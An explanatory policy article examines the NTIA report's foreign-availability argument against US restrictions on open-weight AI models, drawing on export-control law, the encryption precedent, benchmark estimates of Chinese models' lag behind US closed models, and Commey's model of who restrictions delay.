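# The NTIA report's foreign-availability argument against US restrictions on open-weight AI models

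## What the NTIA report said about foreign models

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President, recommended that the government not restrict the publication of AI model weights for the time being. One drawback of a restriction, it said, was that other countries might still allow publication, so the risks would remain whatever the United States did. Export-control lawyers call this argument foreign availability, meaning that a national control fails to keep an item from its targets because they can get a comparable one abroad. The argument bears on any proposal to limit open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because a limit that one country imposes alone binds only the developers within that country's reach.

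### Weights, and why publication is final

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it calculates an output from an input, such as a typed question. A developer sets them by training the model on a very large number of examples. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a hosted service, which allows the developer to refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from scratch and can remove the developer's safeguards.

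A hosting site can delete its copy of a model's weights, but according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), people who have already downloaded them can pass them on by other means. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. CNAS (2024), a Washington national security think tank, said in its comment to the agency that developers cannot recall weights if someone later discovers a dangerous capability in them. NTIA concluded that restrictions work best before a given capability has appeared in any open-weight model. By the same reasoning, a US rule cannot keep a capability out of circulation once a foreign laboratory has released an open-weight model that has it.

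### Origin and recommendation

President Biden commissioned the report in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", a legal category for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters. To qualify, a model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

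NTIA published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024 and gave the public until 27 March to reply. Among other things, it asked how long after a closed model is deployed an open model of similar performance usually appears, what risks might come from differences in access between jurisdictions, and which countries the United States most needed to work with. NTIA received 332 comments, held two public events and issued the report on 30 July 2024.

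The report compares three policies: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. NTIA recommends monitoring. It says the government should collect evidence, including tests of closed models as an early sign of what open ones will be able to do, and evaluate that evidence against thresholds set for each risk. The government should also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. If the evidence crosses a threshold, NTIA says the government should act, which could include restricting access to weights.

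NTIA's main reason for not recommending restrictions in 2024 was that the evidence was insufficient to show either that they were appropriate then or that they never would be. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds beyond what closed models, other technology and already released models make possible. On weapons of mass destruction, for instance, NTIA stated that no model then in existence, open or closed, gave more help than material already on the Internet, but that future models might. It also argued that a ban would prevent some of the research needed to determine whether restrictions were warranted.

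### Where foreign supply comes in

On page 37, in a list of drawbacks of restricting weights, NTIA wrote that if other countries with the present or future capacity to develop such models do not restrict them in a similar way, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy." Later debate has focused on this sentence. It appears between a remark that some harmful image models are too small to fall under the legal definition and a remark on the First Amendment. NTIA did not estimate how likely the condition was to hold, name any country or cite any evidence for the claim.

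In the same list, NTIA warned that restrictions could push investment and talent to more permissive jurisdictions, strengthen adversaries and competitors, and leave the United States and its allies with less control over the distribution of particular weights. It qualified this warning too, saying that narrow restrictions on certain classes of models might do less harm than broad ones.

On page 46, NTIA discusses how a future restriction might work and writes that its effectiveness depends "in significant part on international alignment" on the scope and nature of the rules. It therefore advised giving priority to international collaboration. Endnote 89 quotes a comment from RAND, a policy research organisation, which advised anyone trying to control open models to consider which foreign actors could re-create equally capable ones. The quoted passage does not say which actors, if any, could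 do so, and it ends mid-sentence as RAND begins to give its reason.

Foreign supply takes up a few sentences in a report of some fifty pages before its endnotes, and the central sentence is conditional. NTIA's worked example of a future decision leaves it out. The example concerns help with making a weapon, and its two indicators are how much specialist training a person would still need and how hard the materials are to obtain. If an average adult could build the weapon but the materials are heavily regulated, the only option in NTIA's grid is to restrict access to models. NTIA presented the grid as an illustration of method, and elsewhere in the report it asked officials to weigh the difficulties of international enforcement when they set thresholds. Still, the omission suggests that the agency did not regard foreign supply as decisive.

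Early accounts of the report did not treat foreign availability as decisive either. NTIA (2024) did not mention foreign supply as a reason against restrictions in the fact sheet it released with the report. Axios mentioned foreign adversaries only as people who might get hold of powerful code. The advocacy group Public Knowledge welcomed the outcome and praised NTIA for finding that concrete evidence did not support many of the proposed justifications for restriction. Summaries that make foreign availability the report's central argument overstate its importance.

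Another passage in the report weakens the foreign-availability argument. On page 20, NTIA cited Stanford's AI Index for 2024 to say that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models developed in other countries, including "countries of concern". Developers there could use the American weights and save the money and time of building their own, as some Chinese laboratories had begun to do with the design of Meta's Llama models. NTIA thought that such releases might speed up military uses of AI that US controls on chip exports aim to slow, though it called the size of the effect unknown. If American open models were that far ahead, a US restriction in 2024 would have withheld something that foreign developers could not yet replace. The two passages are compatible, since the sentence on page 37 covers future capacity as well as present. But NTIA did not discuss them together,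 and its own description of the field implies that the condition for the foreign-availability argument was at best partly met when the report came out.

### The argument in steps

NTIA never laid the argument out in full. A version strong enough to defeat a proposed restriction needs six steps.

1. Developers outside the United States can build models comparable to those the restriction would cover. Tests of actual models can confirm or refute this factual claim, and the answer may differ from one capability to another.
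2. Those developers will publish the weights. This is a factual prediction about the plans of foreign companies and the policies of their governments.
3. A US rule cannot stop them. Here the claim is also factual, but it concerns cause and effect, and so needs evidence on how far foreign developers rely on American weights, chips or other inputs.
4. Therefore the risk remains. This is an inference, and it holds only if the foreign model is a substitute, that is, good enough for the particular task the restriction is meant to prevent.
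5. Restriction has costs at home, in lost research, competition and talent. The existence of these costs is a factual matter. Their weight against security is a matter of judgment.
6. Therefore a restriction by the United States alone is not worthwhile. This last inference compares the costs with whatever protection the restriction still gives.

NTIA asserted that the risks would persist if the claims about foreign capacity and foreign publication were true, but it did not assert either claim. It described the domestic costs mostly with the word "could", and the report does not include the final comparison.

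The move from persisting risk to a worthless restriction is easier to examine with symbols. Let *R* be the harm to expect if US developers may publish a certain class of models, *R\** the harm to expect if they may not while foreign developers carry on, and *C* the domestic cost of the rule. The restriction is worthwhile when

*R* − *R\** > *C*.

The claim that the risks persist means only that *R\** is greater than zero. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that *R\** is so close to *R* that the difference is less than *C*. If a foreign model arrives a year later or does the dangerous task less well, *R\** stays above zero but may still be far below *R*. The warning about talent moving abroad raises the opposite possibility, that a restriction could strengthen foreign developers enough to push *R\** above *R*. The restriction would then do harm even if *C* were zero. Both possibilities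 are consistent with what NTIA wrote.

The conclusion also applies only to a restriction that the United States imposes alone. Someone who accepts every step of the argument may still favour a joint restriction with other countries that produce models.

### Foreign availability in export-control law

US export-control law contains an older and more precise form of this argument. Section 4(c) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *General provisions* (2000), barred the President from controlling exports of goods or technology that he determined were available without restriction from foreign sources "in sufficient quantities and comparable in quality" to the American product, so as to make the controls ineffective. Congress added the ineffectiveness requirement in 1985.

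The section allowed the President to keep a control despite foreign availability if adequate evidence showed that lifting it would harm national security or foreign policy. Congress also told the President to strongly emphasize negotiations to eliminate the foreign supply. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), Congress amended the law in 1988 to forbid unilateral national security controls on items with foreign availability.

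The Commerce Department's rules, which were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, define each element. Under their *Introduction*, a foreign item is of comparable quality if it matches the controlled one in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. An item is available "in fact" to a country that makes it or can get it from a third country. A quantity is sufficient if it would defeat the control's purpose. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, treats a control on a rival state as ineffective when keeping it would not limit that state's access to items that contribute significantly to its military potential. The Secretary of Commerce decides from the evidence whether foreign availability exists. If the President overrides a finding that it does, he must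 actively pursue talks with the governments of the supplying countries.

For model weights, the foreign-availability test would depend mostly on quality. Quantity hardly matters because anyone can copy the file, so one foreign release could supply every user in the world. Whether a foreign model performs comparably, judged by the purpose of the control, is the same question as whether it is a substitute for the US model.

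NTIA named the Export Administration Act as one possible legal basis for restricting weights, but set aside questions of legal authority. Congress had already replaced most of that Act with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The current U.S. Code has a softer policy, which states that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources are "generally" less effective, and that the government should limit them to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. It also states that multilateral controls are the most effective.

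### The encryption precedent

People usually cite the 1990s dispute over encryption as the precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government said it needed controls on strong encryption for national security, foreign policy and law enforcement, while industry complained that the rules stopped American firms from selling what foreign firms already sold.

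Both sides cited the number and quality of foreign products. A survey ending in December 1997 found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated it in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* and counted 805 products from 35 countries. They judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average. At least 167 of the 805, about one in five, used algorithms they classed as strong, such as Triple DES. The total was therefore much larger than the number of products that could replace strong American encryption. Part of the funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, so the findings call for some caution. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world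 markets and that some foreign products might be less secure than advertised.

President Clinton (1996) determined in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* that exports of encryption could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed or appeared to exist. He exempted these products from section 4(c) on the ground that nobody could argue the facts of foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products but did not have to. Supporters of the PROTECT Act wanted the opposite, and one told a U.S. Senate hearing that the bill would allow exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. In January 2000 the administration substantially loosened the controls on commercial products.

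The episode gives the foreign-availability argument some support, because foreign supply grew under the controls and the government eventually retreated. But a president also kept the control while accepting that comparable products might exist abroad. The episode is also a weak guide to AI models, because encryption was much easier to reproduce. A small firm in any country could write a program from the published Triple DES specification and get the same cipher an American firm used. Training a leading AI model takes enormous computing resources, and two models of similar size can differ widely in what they help a user do.

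## Checking whether a comparable foreign model exists

Tests can check whether comparable foreign models exist, the first step of the foreign-availability argument. One relevant measurement is what NTIA calls the policymaking runway (p. 43), the time before open models catch up with closed ones. NTIA expected its length to affect how fast officials must react. It also suggested comparing open and closed models on complex tasks over time, to see when an open model was about to catch up. But NTIA did not separate the runway by country. An American or a Chinese open-weight release can end it, so a short runway is not in itself evidence that comparable foreign models exist.

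### Three different gaps

The comparison that decides the foreign-availability argument is between the best foreign open-weight model and the particular US model whose release is in question. People who write about "the gap" may instead be comparing the world's best open-weight models with its best closed ones, as NTIA's runway does, or Chinese models with American ones, whether or not anyone can download them.

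The three can produce very different results. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B a week before the NTIA report. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it only 71 days behind the best closed models, but it was American. A Chinese model can narrow the Chinese-American gap before its weights are public. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026, and Anzen Research dates the release of the weights to 27 July.

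Whether a comparable foreign model exists depends on the US model in question, as two from December 2026 show. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Ergo scored 323 on the general index that Raschka uses, the highest of any American open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had been free to download since 4 November. If a US rule had blocked Ergo, people could still have got at least as much general ability, as this index measures it, from a Chinese model. But if Anthropic had proposed to publish the weights of its closed model Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, no foreign open-weight model would have been comparable.

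The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models partly for their "near-frontier performance". It also found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted. These findings support the foreign-availability argument for the models US companies have been publishing, but not for the stronger ones they keep closed.

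### How evaluators estimate a lag

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. After that, the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

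The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which like NTIA belongs to the Commerce Department, adapts a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

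CAISI (2026) applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI ran nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighting each field equally. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about fourteen times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

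DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate differs because it used different tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored V4 Pro at 90% and GPT-5.5 at 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model for public benchmarks, the questions can leak into training data, and companies choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

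CAISI is still an American agency grading foreign competitors. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that it showed "American AI dominates". A second government's estimate is therefore useful. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older on 70 short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not itself been at the frontier.

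### What the numbers can hide

Some writers express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap between Chinese and American AI at about 3%. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the gap between open and closed models fell from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks. Such gaps necessarily shrink as both sides approach full marks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of high-school mathematics problems and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But on a test of building software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

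Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that it is a mistake to use one fixed set of benchmarks for models of every period, because each benchmark is a product of its era. An old test cannot distinguish between two models if it is easy for both.

Other errors make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Evaluators also usually test the official release, which users then improve. Jin and colleagues found that in every size class the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard benchmarks, though the advantage was smaller for larger models.

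The cost of running a model also complicates the comparison. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* documentation, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at about four bits each. At roughly 1.4 terabytes, it is far too large for a personal computer's memory, so most people would need to rent servers or use a hosting company. For those who can run them, the newer Chinese models are often cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A low price makes repeated attempts affordable, which matters if a model succeeds only occasionally. But Chinese models have not always been cheaper. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

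The most serious error in making this argument is to treat a general benchmark score as a measure of a dangerous capability. On GPQA Diamond, Moonshot AI reported 93.5% for K3, 92.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Judged by those scores alone, K3 would be a full substitute for the US models. But when the British and American institutes tested K3 on writing exploits, it scored 32.2%, while top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

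A lag in hacking also does not show a lag in biology, and AISI warns against inferring one from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and it answered more of them than US models did, but the test scored willingness to answer and detail rather than accuracy.

### The record since 2024

NTIA's account of the American lead implied that a US restriction in July 2024 would still have withheld capabilities that foreign models lacked. That lead did not last long. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and presented it as comparable to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then seven months old. In January 2025 it released R1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. On Raschka's index, R1 matched a score that closed models had first reached in September 2024, while Llama 3.1 405B had matched a score they first reached in May. So within six months of the NTIA report,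 a foreign open-weight model had overtaken Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published the week before the report.

Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas they consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that earn American laboratories their money. In September 2025 CAISI tested R1, an updated R1 and DeepSeek V3.1 against four US models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST, the best US model outperformed the DeepSeek models on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, became the most capable Chinese model, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1.

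The estimates for the main Chinese releases depend heavily on what the evaluator measured:

| Model | Weights public | What was compared | Lag at release | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | General index | 130 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Five fields combined | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
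| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Overall capability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Combined cyber score | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | General index | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | General index | 64 days | Raschka |

The most consistent evidence of a narrowing gap comes from AISI, which measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the 2026 models. Other recent estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report for its four-month figure. The model-sharing site Hugging Face put the lag of leading open models at two to five months in its autumn 2026 survey, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese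 news account.

On some tests the lag has disappeared. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used general index. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists a score of 65.7% for the model on a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The trend could still reverse. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag, partly because of US chip controls.

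Defenders of NTIA's reasoning can fairly say that later events supported it. The report referred to countries with the "present or future" capacity to build such models, and the future capacity it anticipated existed within months. According to the security publication Lawfare, open-weight models are now close enough to the frontier to be extremely useful for various offensive cyber tasks.

Critics answer that a lag of a few months still matters if the newest capabilities are the dangerous ones. AISI gives this view some support by describing the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It also reports that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and cautions that its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not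 predict when open-weight models will match them. The average lag on older abilities would therefore be a poor guide to what a restriction on models at that level would withhold.

### A test case: Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a good test case for whether a foreign substitute exists, because CAISI has measured its skill at a specific dangerous task, exploiting software flaws. CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and its patch, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI's score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches across all the flaws, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's code on the target.

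Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. GLM-5.2, probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it appeared in June, scored 21.4%. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The second GLM-5.2 result suggests that scores can vary by two or three points between evaluations, far too little to close the gap with Mythos Preview. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20. More than two months after Mythos Preview appeared, the best foreign open-weight model that UK AISI and CAISI had tested was still well short of it.

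The result is different for an earlier US model, Claude Opus 4.6. Four months after Anthropic released that model, both institutes judged GLM-5.2 roughly equal to it on their broader cyber measures. If the lag of 4 to 7 months had also held for Mythos Preview, a Chinese open-weight model would have matched it between August and November 2026.

The evidence on whether a foreign model has matched Mythos Preview is indirect. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training and said it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Someone with the weights could try to train the missing skills back in. According to K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026), a news report in Russian, the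 evaluation company Vals found that a DeepSeek model came only slightly behind Daybreak, a cyber model that OpenAI offers to a restricted group, at breaking into computer networks. This suggests that the gap may be small for some kinds of attack, but it does not establish a match with Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits.

The case for a foreign substitute is stronger for attacks on poorly protected networks. UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least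 once. Real attempts would be riskier for the attacker, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found K3 especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Once K3's weights were out, it was too late for a restriction to keep this ability from the public, but one aimed at Mythos Preview's skill with browser exploits would still have had some effect in July.

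## What a US release would add to what is already available

A US restriction may still reduce harm even if a foreign open-weight model can do the task that officials want to prevent. Its benefit depends on how much harm the US model would add, which is the expected harm if that model is published (*R*) minus the expected harm if it is not (*R\**).

### NTIA's three conditions

On pages 10 and 11 of its report, NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

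1. The risk is greater when a dual-use foundation model's weights are public than when they are closed.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the legal definition.
3. The risk comes from models that developers have yet to publish, and goes beyond the risk from weights already in circulation.

The foreign-availability argument depends on comparing a new US release with weights that are already available. A Chinese open-weight model matters because it raises the level of capability that a new US release must exceed before it adds any risk. It does not affect whether open weights are riskier than closed ones or than a search engine. The earlier model's country of origin makes no difference, so Meta's Llama models count toward the baseline as much as DeepSeek's do.

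NTIA's sentence about foreign countries on page 37 uses a broader baseline than the condition on page 11. It includes countries that may develop such models in the future, while the condition counts only weights that people can already download. An official who adds a Chinese model expected next spring to the baseline is relying on a forecast and assuming that delaying access until spring has no value.

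Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the marginal-risk framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, dated the day after NTIA opened its request for comment. They ask an analyst to name the threat and the likely attackers, estimate the risk that exists without open models, and list the defences already in place. The analyst then shows what open models add to that risk, considers how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions. They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

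In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had similar tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and some of these models ran on a phone. They thought it was generally too late to stop the underlying models from spreading, but they still considered it feasible and worthwhile to act against versions tailored for abuse. A narrow control can therefore be useful even when everyone already has a general substitute.

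They also warned that the framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover risks that nobody has thought of. A policymaker who finds that the marginal risk is low therefore still has to compare *R* − *R\** with the domestic cost *C*.

### Objections to marginal reasoning

Each release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of small additions can pass without anyone examining the total. If officials allowed any model that raised an attacker's chance of success by less than five percentage points over the best public model, six successive releases that each added four points would raise it by 24 points without triggering a review. If two countries are publishing models, developers in each can cite the other's latest as the baseline.

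Officials can answer this by measuring from a fixed date, or by setting a threshold for total capability instead of the increment. NTIA's proposed thresholds for each risk could do this. But officials would have to act before the release that would cross the threshold, since nobody can withdraw the earlier releases. Defences also change, so adding up capabilities since 2024 will overstate the harm if people have patched the flaws that an old model could exploit.

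Timing is a harder problem because, as NTIA concedes on page 11, evidence for a restriction "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released." If officials require proof of marginal risk from a model's actual use, any restriction will come too late for that model.

The tests of closed models that NTIA recommends would give some warning, and developers can also test for misuse before they release a model. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them as an attacker might (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Outsiders had only eleven days to test Kimi K3 before its weights appeared. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they give little idea of how many people will misuse it.

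The argument also faces the moral objection that "someone else will do it" does not justify a harmful act. NTIA accepted this. It wrote that marginal reasoning "does not mean that it is wise" to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist, and it wanted the risks of both open and closed models managed. NTIA said it used marginal risk to avoid unduly stricter rules for open models than for systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. That principle is meant for regulators and does not justify a developer's decision to release an unsafe model.

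The reply is that a developer's responsibility and a law's effectiveness are separate matters. A company may be wrong to publish a dangerous model when an equivalent Chinese one is already on the same website, even if a law against publishing it might protect nobody. This reply is sound when the substitute is already public, but much weaker when the substitute is only expected, because if a developer publishes first on the basis of that forecast, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. Foreign developers can use the same excuse, so both sides may publish models that each would have withheld if the other had done the same.

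### How much a release adds, and to whom

Commey built a mathematical model with three groups of users to work out whom a restriction delays. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, may steal weights, buy access to a hosted model through intermediaries, or train their own model on its outputs. Defenders, such as the people who maintain open-source software, often lack these options. Opportunists are attackers with few resources who act mainly when access is easy.

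Under a restriction, a member of each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The probability of still lacking one after *t* years is exp(−λ*t*), where exp(*x*) means e to the power *x*. If the restricted model would give that person a capability worth *q*, publishing it immediately adds, on average,

*q* × exp(−λ*t*)

to what the person would otherwise have had at time *t*. Commey's rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which imply average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The formula then gives these additions:

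| Group | Rate per year | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.62*q* | 0.39*q* | 0.15*q* |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.70*q* | 0.50*q* | 0.25*q* |
| Opportunists with no other route | About 0 | About *q* | About *q* | About *q* |

After a year, most of the sophisticated adversaries have found a substitute, but the restriction still withholds 39% of the capability from them on average, compared with 50% from defenders. Publication therefore helps defenders more unless the model is over about 1.28 times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, since exp(0.95 − 0.70) ≈ 1.28. Commey chose the rates behind these figures for illustration, and lists the time sophisticated actors need to find a substitute among the quantities not yet measured.

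Opportunists gain the most from publication because they cannot steal weights from a laboratory or train a rival model, so they would otherwise lack the capability. A restriction aimed at them is just as effective if only a government can obtain a substitute.

The inference that restriction achieves nothing is strongest for a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. A restriction cannot take that capability away, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. In this case Commey finds that publication with default safeguards is better for society than control when

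Δ*b* + Δ*h* − Δ*m* > *ρ*Δ*I*.

Here Δ*h* is the harm that defenders prevent each year with the published model, Δ*b* is the change in other yearly benefits, and Δ*m* is the added misuse by opportunists each year. Δ*I* is the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights, which the discount rate *ρ* converts into a yearly amount. Added misuse by opportunists can therefore justify a restriction that has no effect on the state.

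### When anyone can download the substitute

A foreign open-weight release changes the result for opportunists, because they can download it too. Commey's formula does not describe such a release well, because it assumes that people find substitutes independently and at different times, whereas everyone can download published weights on the same day. The calculation that follows extends the model and is not one of the paper's results.

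Suppose comparable foreign weights appear six months after a US developer would have published. Until then, US publication adds *q* × exp(−λ*t*), as before. After that it adds nothing, because everyone has a substitute. The restriction therefore delays opportunists by six months at most. It delays the average sophisticated adversary by

(1 − exp(−0.95 × 0.5)) / 0.95 ≈ 0.40 years,

or 4.8 months, and the average defender by 5.1 months. If the foreign weights are already public, all three delays are zero. For a US model at the frontier, six months is within the range of lags that evaluators have measured for Chinese models.

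The calculation also depends on people being able to run the foreign model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, for Kimi K3. The larger version of gpt-oss runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. An open-weight US model as capable as K3 that ran on one such processor would add a great deal for an attacker who cannot afford a cluster, even though K3's weights are already public. The attacker could use K3 through a hosting company, but the company would know which model the customer was running and might be able to monitor for misuse.

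If the developer gives selected defenders the model first, they can use a delay of a few months to find and patch flaws. In Commey's model, the probability that a representative defender finishes in time is

*μ*/(*μ* + λ) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + λ)*τ*)),

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the adversary's rate of finding a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the window. With Commey's illustrative *μ* of 2.5 a year and a six-month window, the probability is about 60%. If defenders need two years on average, it falls to 18%. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software flaws found with AI and passes them to government and infrastructure operators. It might speed up this work, but the announcement gave no figures for repairs.

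With Commey's baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for a period and then publish. This comes slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards and well ahead of permanent control. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards came first in 44%, selected access followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. When Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions, permanent control came first in 32% and immediate publication with safeguards in 33%. Commey does not conclude that publication is better, and the percentages depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

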